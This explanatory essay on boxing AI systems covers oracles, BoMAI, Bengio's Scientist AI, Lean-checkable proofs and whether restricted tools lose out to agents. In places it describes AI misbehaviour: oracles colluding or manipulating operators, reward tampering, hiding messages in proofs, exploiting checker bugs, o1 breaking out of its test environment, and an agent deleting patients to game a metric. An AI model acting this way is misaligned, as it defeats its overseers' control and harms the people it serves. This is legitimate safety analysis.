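Separate oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose developers believe that all 32 possible five-bit messages are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and one of them may be dangerous. If the developers can test the first half before they ask for the second, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down, so it gains nothing by cooperating with the other. If they can test only the complete answer, the two oracles may be able to collude.

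### Ending the rewards before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) allows a much richer conversation. It places a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.

The system is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that it tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which runs from when the operator starts the session until the operator presses the button to open the door or time runs out. Pressing the button ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining rewards are zero. The operator therefore can't do anything outside the room until the AI has received every reward it tries to maximise. Gaining power in the outside world might raise its rewards in later episodes,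 but the AI doesn't count those when it chooses what to say.

For this to work, the AI has to believe that nothing outside the box can affect its current reward. BoMAI learns how the world works from experience, and its experience fits more than one theory. Its reward could be the number the operator gives, or it could be the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody outside might change later. These two theories make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An AI that adopted the second one might persuade the operator to start a process outside the box that would alter the memory.

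Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory during an episode. They assume that modelling the room and the outside world together takes more memory than modelling the room alone. They found some support for this on a public leaderboard, where, among the better-performing systems, those that worked in larger simulated environments used more memory.

Given that assumption, the paper proves that with a large enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will probably settle on theories in which outside events cannot affect its current reward. The result holds only in the long run, so it offers no protection in the early episodes. BoMAI also can't run on any real computer, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

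A version that people could run would still try to please its operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing solutions, and to make them correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They consider this manageable because an AI with no goals outside the box gives people time to find their mistakes. After one solution fails, a better-informed team can go back into the box, hear the next proposal and ask the AI for the best argument against it.

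That seems reasonable for a faulty mathematical argument, but less so for a faulty drug, which patients may have taken before anyone discovers the fault. BoMAI has no incentive to plan harm outside the room, but the operator can still leave the room with a harmful design.

### Predicting without pursuing anything

Carefully designed rewards can make manipulation pointless for an AI that pursues rewards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather build an AI that pursues no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would form theories to explain its data and estimate how likely various statements are to be true. The researchers hoped it could help human scientists and check actions that AI agents propose.

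In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop this alternative. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero treats agency as a combination of what a system can do, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. It wants to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. The plan therefore includes a box, but relies mainly on the system having no aims of its own.

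The main result of 2026 is a theoretical one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make a mathematical case that training is very unlikely to give such a system hidden aims. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Bengio and colleagues propose to "train the AI within the box", so that it probably never develops preferences at all. Two features of the training are meant to achieve this:

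- **Separating facts from claims.** A language model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. The Predictor, the part of the Scientist AI that makes the estimates, gets most of its text in the form "this person wrote X on this date". It has to explain why the person wrote X, and one possible explanation is that X is true.
- **Ignoring the effects of answers.** Developers train the Predictor to explain a fixed set of data. They never reward an answer because users liked it, or keep one version of the model because its forecasts had good results after release. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

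A separate program, the scaffold, handles any actions, such as searching or using tools. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts what the patch might do. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much compared with saying nothing.

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

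P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they satisfy the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As a made-up example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps and succeeds only if the Predictor wrongly calls every step safe. If the Predictor had an independent one-in-ten chance of making each mistake, it would make all 50 with probability one in 10⁵⁰.

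But mistakes with a common cause are not independent. If training happened to produce a small mechanism in the network that pursued some goal, it could cause all 50 mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that their method never rewards such a mechanism for its effects, so C should be small. This is a good reason to expect less hidden goal-seeking than in systems trained on results. But the argument doesn't measure C, and the theorem gives little reassurance if C is large.

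The theorem also covers only dangers from the Predictor's own hidden aims, not misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that developers build on top of it. The paper lists what the process of separating facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that the team has proposed experiments to test them. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the system as something researchers were building.

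LawZero also says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the Predictor's estimates, but the guardrail, like any cautious checker, will sometimes withhold useful answers.

### Does following advice create an agent?

Even an honest predictor can do harm when people act on its answers. In an online discussion of the 2025 proposal, one commenter argued that anyone who runs the experiments the system suggests, or acts on its advice in any way, has made it an agent. Another replied that agency depends on how developers train a system, not on what people do with its answers.

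The reply is right that an agent with a goal differs in an important way from an honest oracle. An agent that wants a certain outcome will choose whichever answer brings it about, so it will change its answer if people change their plans. An honest oracle gives the same answer whatever people intend to do, except when the answer itself affects the outcome. People can act on its answers without giving it a goal, just as a farmer can bring in the hay because of a weather forecast without giving the forecasting system a goal.

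But people can easily build an agent around an honest oracle. One critic pointed out that an AI that only rates chess moves differs from a chess player mainly in what people call its output. If someone always plays the move it rates highest, the combination will play to win. Another participant imagined asking an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installing whatever it wrote. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept the point and warn that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and then reporting the result of each action back to it.

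In such a loop the goal comes from the user, so a hidden aim inside the predictor isn't a concern, but users can choose bad goals or describe good ones badly. If the hospital asks which change to its booking system would lower the average wait the most, the honest answer may be to delete the patients who have waited longest from the list. A manager who read that answer would reject it, but a program that automatically applied the top-rated change would delete them. Requiring a person's approval is therefore useful even when the AI is completely honest.

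Honesty also doesn't always determine which answer to give. A forecast that a bank will fail could start a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that it will survive could calm its customers and keep it open. If either forecast would come true, a system that picks between them is choosing what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to make such choices by explicit rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) looks for a rule that leaves the system no discretion.

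### Answers that people can check

Alice needs to worry much less about the AI's aims if its answers are checkable, meaning she can test whether they are correct without trusting the AI. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right, even if a misaligned AI supplied the numbers.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, suggested starting with mathematics. They treated algebra software as a simple oracle and wanted to connect it to theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof. They warned that a larger AI might exploit flaws in such software to give hard-to-verify answers that advance a plan its users couldn't see.

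The best-known program of this kind is Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In a Lean proof, every step must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

Lean rejects a proof that skips a step, however plausible it sounds. This is especially helpful with AI-written proofs, because language models tend to bridge gaps in an argument with plausible-sounding filler, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026). Human experts can need months to trust a long proof, and they may miss some of the filler.

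In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had understood hardly any of the proofs when OpenAI released them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called the construction in the proof "alien craziness". The construction sounds very like the alien machine in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, which they thought people would have little hope of verifying. But Lean could verify the proof before anyone understood it. People can know that a superhuman answer is correct without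 understanding it if it comes in a form that a much simpler program can check.

The next month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading the proof would take about 600 days.

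A checker can also narrow the channel between the AI and people. A proof of 17.4 million lines has plenty of room for hidden messages or persuasion. But if people see only the result of Lean's check, valid or not, they receive one bit. They don't have to take a "valid" on trust, as they would an ordinary oracle's "yes". The AI could still withhold a proof it had found, so a failure to produce one shows very little. And mathematicians who want to learn from the proof will have to read it, which reopens the wide channel.

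The checker has to be secure. Lean's kernel has had bugs that let it accept a proof that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to "prove" something false. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the same proof through a second, independently written checker, since an exploit that works on one may not work on the other. Still, Aaronson wrote in November that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had turned out to need retracting.

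People must also check that the formal statement means what they think it does. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but if a definition is wrong, Lean may have confirmed a different theorem from the one intended. Checking the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof millions of lines long.

Computer experiments are harder to check than proofs. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 AI agents wrote studies and linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. Other agents could test a result by rerunning the code. This can show that a number is right, but the experiment may still have measured the wrong thing.

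No existing program can determine from a new drug's formula whether the drug is safe. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort, with biomedical research, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. A one-year trial also can't detect a harm that takes ten years to appear.

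These gaps matter much more if the AI chose the drug to cause harm. An honest mistake might cause harm early or late, so a trial has a fair chance of catching it. A misaligned AI that knew how the trial worked could choose a drug whose harm would appear only after the trial ends. It could also design a machine that fails only under conditions engineers don't think to test. When people can't fully check an answer, they have to rely more on the AI's aims or on limits to what it can propose.

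Many practical answers can be partly checked. If the AI proposes a new timetable for hip operations, a simple program can confirm in seconds that no surgeon is booked in two places at once and no patient has been dropped from the list. But the hospital has to use the timetable for several months to learn whether patients wait less.

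## Why might a boxed AI be slow and unhelpful?

A boxed AI's answers, even correct ones, have no effect until somebody uses them. People have to take the time to ask it the right questions, collect the data it needs, check its replies and carry out its suggestions. Yudkowsky and Soares's AI buried in concrete is the extreme case, but most boxes would let some useful work through. How much depends on how long it takes to work out what to do and then do it, and on how often somebody has to stop and approve a step.

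### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a general AI running as a tool could be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he could. If he dislikes a route, he can change a setting and get another.

Karnofsky thought that programmers could run almost any software as a tool, because working out an answer and acting on it are separate steps. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it spoke its answers, but it could have displayed its best candidates with a score beside each instead. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that all intelligence works by considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying one out. If so, developers could leave out the last step without losing any of the intelligence.

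Karnofsky also thought that complex plans usually fail when people can't try them out and correct them. If a team built a superintelligent agent with goals it believed were safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked the team's reasoning. With a tool, people could carry out a small part of a plan, see what happened and ask again. They could even use the tool to study how a goal would turn out before giving it to an agent.

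One objection was that a tool needs fresh data, and collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work from the data it had and report what other data would help. Its developers might also allow it a few harmless actions, such as search engine queries, and stop reviewing a type of request once experience showed that such requests caused no trouble. That is a sensible way to run a boxed AI, although each review the developers drop makes the tool a little more like an agent.

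The analogy with Google Maps is weakest when people have to understand the plan. A driver can follow 20 turns and notice if one leads into a lake. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Tools versus agents* that a superintelligent tool's best plan would look more like a list of algorithms to run, laboratories to fund and politicians to email. People would have to judge the plan by the tool's own summary, and Armstrong thought producing a good summary was "nearly the entirety of the problem". He considered a tool only slightly safer than a free agent.

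Long plans also make a tool less useful. People can read every step, which is slow, or trust the summary, which gives up much of the safety they wanted. Armstrong accepted that tools work very well for finding routes, but he expected agents to be much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. The next step in such work often depends on the result of the last one, so the user has to keep asking the tool for new instructions.

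### When people are the slowest part

Gwern Branwen made the best-known case against tool AIs in 2016. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that agents would get more done than tools and would also become more intelligent.

The argument about getting things done rests on Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. It gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

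speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part is now. The term 1 − p is the share taken by everything else. If a step takes 10% of the time, even removing it completely makes the whole job only 11% faster.

Gwern's example is a program that trades shares within fractions of a second. Suppose a person oversees each trade and accounts for half the delay. Making the program ten times faster then speeds up the whole process 1.8 times, and making it a thousand times faster speeds it up 1.998 times. However fast the program gets, the whole process can never become more than twice as fast.

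In the same example, the pressure to remove the person grows as the program gets faster. With the original program, removing the person doubles the speed of trading. Once the program is ten times faster, the person accounts for ten-elevenths of the remaining delay, and removing them makes trading 11 times faster. If the program is a hundred times faster than the original, removing the person makes trading 101 times faster. Gwern infers that a firm might accept a replacement that is worse than the person in several ways, as long as it is quick or cheap enough.

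People who approve an AI's actions may also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players mostly chose between the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because an opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves the moves of a much better player can only slow the game down or make the play worse.

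Chess suits this argument unusually well, because the program can see the whole board and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A hospital manager, by contrast, may know that a ward will close next month when the AI's data doesn't include it. But the manager can only help if there is time to think. Gwern reports that the US Air Force had trouble finding enough pilots to oversee its drones, and saw signs that their workload was leading them to approve decisions without properly checking them. An approval step like that still causes delay but no longer provides much protection.

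### Faster code, slower software

Software companies now have the problem that Amdahl's law describes. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports that at Google's Office of the CTO, where people and AI agents work together, the slow part of producing software is now reviewing the code and fitting it into the rest of the product, rather than writing it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used Microsoft's records and the public work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate how AI coding tools affect output. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised the amount of code by 228% but the number of software releases by only 10%. With agents that work alongside a programmer, code rose by 741% and releases by 20%. Adding agents that work on their own brought the rise in releases to 30%, though developers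 were by then saving 180% more sets of changes.

A blogger who reviewed *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* put these results into Amdahl's formula. If saving changes became 2.8 times faster and releasing software only 1.3 times faster, p is about 0.36. The other two generations of tools gave almost the same figure. If p stayed at 0.35, even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only about half.

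This is the best real-world estimate of p here, but it doesn't measure how much a box slows the work. Only some of the remaining time goes on reviewing the AI's work. The rest goes on meetings, planning and deciding what to build, which took time before AI tools existed. A release is also a rough unit, since a team could put twice as many improvements into each one. And if a company lets agents plan, test and approve the software too, more of the job speeds up, so p changes and the ceiling rises.

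### Approving more at once

Amdahl's formula assumes that the size of the job stays the same. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster machines usually take on bigger jobs. His version is

speed-up = (1 − q) + q × s

where q is the share of time that the fast part takes up once it is running fast. Suppose a manager spends half an hour approving a plan, and an AI then works for half an hour at 100 times human speed. In one hour they do what would once have taken 50.5 hours. Making the AI faster keeps helping, because the manager's half hour now covers more work.

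How much time approval takes depends heavily on what each approval covers. The hospital's manager would need 250 hours to review 5,000 booking changes at three minutes each. The manager could instead spend an hour reviewing one rule, such as "offer a cancelled slot to the next patient who can arrive in time", and let the AI apply it 5,000 times. The AI could then fill the half-past-nine slot within seconds, without waiting for a decision about that patient.

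The drawback is that a mistake in the rule can affect everyone it covers. If the rule ignores how urgently patients need treatment, the AI may keep passing over people in severe pain who live too far away to arrive at short notice. A manager reviewing individual bookings might notice this after a few dozen.

### Building a house

Construction is a useful example because planning a house and building it are very different kinds of work. All the numbers in this table are invented, and are based on a house that takes 100 hours to plan and 900 hours to build.

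| Arrangement | Planning | Building | Approval | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 | 900 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| AI gives perfect, instant advice | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 1.1 |
| People plan and run fast machinery | 100 | 90 | 0 | 190 | 5.3 |
| AI plans and runs fast machinery | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 11 |
| The same, but people approve each step | 0 | 90 | 200 | 290 | 3.4 |

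Suppose a house takes 1,000 hours to build, 100 for planning and 900 for laying bricks. Perfect advice from an AI saves only the 100 hours of planning, because people still have to lay the bricks. Machinery that builds ten times faster saves 810 hours, so the job takes 190 hours even if people do the planning. If the AI both plans the house and runs the machinery, the job takes 90 hours, but having people approve every step brings it to 290. The builder would then finish sooner by planning the house without AI and using the machinery. If people approved only the overall design, in 20 hours, the job would take 110 hours, a speed-up of 9.1 times.

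The example probably makes advice look less useful than it is, because a better plan can also reduce the work that follows. If the AI found a design that needed only 450 hours of building, advice alone would make the job 2.2 times faster. The AI might also save the whole 1,000 hours by warning the builder that the site floods. When people don't know what to do, advice can save far more time than planning usually takes.

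Approval can also save time. Suppose the unsupervised machinery has a one-in-four chance of making a mistake that takes 1,000 hours to fix, and that people approving each step would always catch it. Without approval, the house takes an average of 340 hours, 90 to build and 250 for repairs. With approval, it takes 290 hours, 90 to build and 200 for approval. With these figures, approval saves time on average whenever the chance of the mistake is above 20%.

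These sums count every human decision as a delay, which some people would object to. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI to enhance human flourishing and not to act as a proxy for human agency. The objection applies to a family choosing where to put the kitchen, because making that choice is part of the reason for building the house. It has less force for repetitive decisions, such as where to lay each brick.

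### What nail guns did to building sites

Real construction tools show how output and injuries can rise together. *Revisiting Pneumatic Nail Gun Trigger Recommendations* (Albers, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) reports that nail guns let carpenters build wooden frames much faster than with hammers. They also caused a new kind of injury. Carpenters had sometimes stepped on nails, but they hadn't accidentally hammered them into themselves or their colleagues. By 2011, nail guns were sending about 37,000 people to emergency rooms every year, according to *Nail Gun Safety*, a guide from the US workplace safety agencies NIOSH and OSHA.

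A nail gun's trigger works rather like an approval rule. With a full sequential trigger, the carpenter must press the gun's tip against the wood, then squeeze the trigger, and release both before firing another nail. With a contact trigger, the carpenter can hold the trigger down and fire a nail each time the tip touches anything, including a colleague. Studies of residential carpenters found twice the risk of injury with contact triggers.

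NIOSH and OSHA found only one study that measured how much the safer, sequential trigger slows work. Ten experienced carpenters each built two small sheds, one with each type of nail gun. The contact trigger made nailing 10% faster but saved less than 1% of the total building time, because the carpenters spent most of their time measuring and cutting. Speed depended more on the carpenter than on the trigger. A study of ten people building sheds can't establish how much time a contractor would lose on a house, but one New Jersey contractor who switched to sequential triggers estimated a few extra hours.

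By Amdahl's law, a limit that affects only a small part of the work adds little to the total time, even if it slows that part a lot. A box that made an AI wait before deleting records, but let it do everything else freely, might barely slow a hospital's work. In the house example, approval causes a long delay because every step needs it.

The comparison fails when the danger comes from the AI's own choices, because a nail gun with a safer trigger doesn't look for another way to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection in If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, where they describe how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some faulty tests. They suggest that a screwdriver able to plan its way out of the toolbox is no longer just a tool. Accident figures from building sites can therefore suggest how much a restriction hampers work and how many unintentional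 mistakes it prevents, but not how well it would contain a misaligned AI.

### Do agents learn better?

Removing the human delay would make an AI more productive but not more intelligent. Gwern also argues that agents should become better thinkers, because they can choose what to learn from and what to spend their effort on.

A system that can choose its own tests may need far fewer of them. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a material fails. A system that receives results from randomly chosen temperatures may need a thousand or so before two fall close enough on either side of the answer. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so it needs ten tests. In general, the number of examples needed falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε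 is the acceptable error.

Gwern also gives less tidy examples. A program trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog, so it helps if the program can choose its next photo. A robot arm moving at random almost never picks anything up, so a recording of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. An arm that can repeat and adjust its most promising movement will improve much sooner.

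But Gwern uses "action" in a much broader sense than people who design boxes do. His list includes choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, which stored examples to study and how to arrange the layers of a neural network. An AI can do all of these on a sealed computer. Much of the practice that made the Go program AlphaGo superhuman can also happen on one. After learning to predict human moves, AlphaGo played against itself, which required a simulated board but no access to the outside world.

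A box prevents only the last kind of action on his list, trying things out in the real environment, and a boxed system can still propose experiments for people to carry out. In the search for the failing temperature, somebody would have to run ten tests at the system's request. If each takes a day, the answer arrives in ten days, which is a short wait for avoiding a thousand tests. A box would slow the robot arm much more, because the arm may need many thousands of attempts and nobody wants to approve each one.

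Gwern's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than his title. Systems that control their own computation and choose their own data often learn better than those that don't. A box reduces this advantage only when the useful data is outside the box and people are slow to fetch it.

### What "at least as capable" means

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose to give its answer and take no other action. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set available to an agent, and V is the value of the result, then

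the best V in A ≥ the best V in T

because every option in T is also in A. Gwern adds two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it has to operate for long enough to repay the cost of exploring.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that an agent is at least as good as a tool, not that it is better. If no action outside T is useful, the two are equally good. For example, being able to send email would give an agent no advantage over a tool at proving a theorem from given axioms. The proof also gives no way to calculate how much better an agent is when there is a difference. That requires looking at a particular task and finding out how much the extra actions help.

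It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, which may not be the ones developers build. A larger set of actions takes longer to explore. Gwern accepts that agents can be harder to build and need more computing power, and he calls reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Within a fixed budget, a simple tool may beat a partly trained agent.

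The most serious gap concerns risk. The inequality holds for whatever the system maximises, which may not be what people want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's AI can recommend a change that cuts the average wait by 12 days. As an agent, it could also fill cancelled slots within seconds and cut the wait by 15 days, or delete the longest-waiting patients from the waiting list and cut the recorded wait by 40. An agent that maximised the recorded improvement would delete the patients. It would score higher than the tool, consistent with the proof, but the hospital would be worse off than with no AI.

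The problem disappears if the agent maximises V and V measures everything that people care about, including the harm. But then its developers have already worked out how to specify its aims, and they no longer need a box to protect them from an agent with the wrong aims.

### Does whoever loosens the box win?

A cautious developer might accept all these drawbacks and still worry about a less cautious rival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that if one company constrains its AI so tightly that it can't act, an AI from somebody more reckless will control the future. In the house example, a builder who skips approval finishes three houses in the time it takes a careful competitor to finish one.

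Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. Gwern thinks people wanted agents all along, since someone who asks for directions would usually rather just arrive. A company may also remove the box gradually, without ever deciding to. In a discussion of Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents*, one commenter asked how to stop people from turning a tool into an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

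In the post, Armstrong argued that the tool might recommend those steps. The AI is its owner's most powerful resource, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to let the AI carry it out. The tool could recommend this without any hidden wish to escape. If a trading firm asks an honest adviser how to trade faster, and a person causes 99% of the delay, the correct answer is to remove the person. A narrow question is less likely to produce this kind of advice. Another commenter gave the example of someone who asks the way to Tunbridge Wells and isn't given the route to Timbuktu.

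The history of nail guns suggests that people may choose a more dangerous option even when they gain very little from it. Albers and colleagues report that the contact trigger remained the more common choice despite its known dangers. Some contractors feared that the safer trigger would reduce productivity, although the only available study had found a difference of less than 1%. If builders will accept double the risk of injury for so small a gain, AI companies may also accept more risk for a larger one.

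But speed doesn't always win. In August 2012, faulty trading software lost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and another firm took the company over. Gwern cites Knight as an example of what happens when firms can't keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. Knight would also have done better with a slower program and a working off switch. Gwern lists regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that may delay the move to agents.

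Whether people keep an approval step depends largely on who bears the harm from accidents. In the house example, approval took 200 hours and saved an average of 250 hours of repairs, so a builder who had to do the repairs would keep it. If the neighbours bore nine-tenths of the damage, approval would save the builder only 25 hours, so the builder would drop it. Misaligned superintelligence is an extreme version of this problem, because the harm could fall on everyone while the profits went to one company. Liability laws, licences and insurance can move some of the cost back to the company, but not if the accident leaves nobody to sue.

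Karnofsky had encountered the competition argument before he published his critique. He replied that a programmer who releases an agent to gain power is already ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals. He thought the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply is a fair point against relying on safer goals alone, but it doesn't make tools any more competitive.

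### Replies to the competition argument

Steve Byrnes answered Gwern more directly in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He suggested that if an oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better one, make the changes themselves and repeat the process. They could also ask it how to design a safe agent. Byrnes offered these ideas with low confidence and added in 2022 that the essay no longer reflected his thinking, but the arguments are still worth considering.

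Under this plan, boxing today's AI need not limit what later systems can do, but the boxed line of systems might still fall behind. A rival can use agents both to design better agents and to run the experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's systems become three times as capable each year and a reckless company's four times. If the careful company started with three times the capability, it would still be ahead after three years, at 81 times the reckless company's starting level against 64, but it would fall behind during the fourth. Helping to build successors is therefore most valuable to a company that already has a lead, or that only needs to reach a certain level of capability rather than stay ahead.

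Byrnes also argued that nobody can avoid the competition problem by choosing a different kind of safe AI, because agents that avoid large side effects or ask permission will lose to agents that don't. Society eventually has to agree not to build the more dangerous version. He thought oracles were a good place to set that limit, because outside inspectors might be able to check a rule like "output pixels onto a screen". It would be much harder to agree on how large a side effect an agent may have. A rogue employee could also quite easily remove an agent's requirement to ask permission, while turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work.

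I think that is the strongest part of his case, though the rule is less clear in a real office. People can copy what appears on the screen into another program, and a company can automate the copying, so an inspector would have to check what happens to the answers as well as what the AI displays. One person who replied to Byrnes doubted that keeping humans technically in the loop would change much in practice. They also expected a company near the limit to insist that its latest upgrade was still permitted, especially if stopping would help a competitor.

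Another reply is that agency contributes much less to intelligence than Gwern supposed. Developers of the first popular chatbots used almost all their computing power to train a model to predict a fixed collection of text, and only a little to turn that model into a helpful assistant. On this view, agents and tools do different jobs but get most of their intelligence from the same fixed data. A company could therefore box the finished model, and the model would keep nearly everything it had learned.

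This is good evidence that a system can become knowledgeable without acting on the world. It is weaker evidence about the best systems of 2026, because developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning. Training on fixed data also doesn't guarantee that a system will be a tool rather than an agent. GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, yet Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate an agent, and an imitation of an agent can act if somebody gives it control of a computer.

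Static training doesn't address the argument about speed either. Even if a boxed model knew exactly the same things about hip operations as an agent, it would still have to wait for the manager.

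## What do tests of restricted AI agents show?

The argument that boxes are slow and unhelpful rests mostly on formulas and analogies, but researchers can now test it by running an agent under two sets of permissions and counting the tasks it completes under each. No test covers all of a box's limits, since most change only what the agent may observe or which kinds of action it may take, and few vary bandwidth or delay.

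### Taking away the tools

The simplest restriction is to remove a model's tools. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and AI companies often publish two scores on it. In one test the model can only reason, and in the other it also has tools such as web search and code execution. R&D World (2026), the software company Vellum and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* collected these scores from the developers' own reports:

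| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

The models that score highest without tools gain the least from them. This is partly because they have fewer wrong answers to fix, but tools also fix a smaller share of those answers. Tools recovered about 10% of the marks that Fable 5.1 was missing and 30% of those that DeepSeek's model was missing. A model that has memorized more probably has less to look up. Opus 5 with tools still scores higher than Fable 5.1 without them, so on this exam, removing Fable 5.1's tools lowers the score more than switching to the weaker Opus 5 with tools.

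The size of the gain also depends on how each company runs the test. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model start with almost the same score, but one gains far more than the other. Anthropic's web page of results for an earlier model on *Humanity's Last Exam* shows how much "tools" can include. The model could search, open pages, run code and work through up to three million tokens (fragments of words), so some of its gain may have come from having more room to work. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam and used a second model to look for answers copied from such sources.

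How much a model loses without tools depends on the kind of work. A mathematics question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so tools mainly help with long calculations and checking, both of which can be done on a sealed computer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its latest models wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a formal language in 30 hours. Models could in principle do that work in a box containing a proof checker and a library of earlier proofs.

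A model doing factual research has to look up what it doesn't remember. Mythos 5 scores 88% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, but without a browser it would have to rely on memory. Developers could put a saved copy of many web pages in the box, which would help with older facts but not with anything published after the copy was made.

Limits on actions reduce performance most in computer work, because the work consists of actions such as clicking and typing. Mythos 5 scores 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well models operate desktop software. If it could not click or type, it would score about zero, even if it knew the software well.

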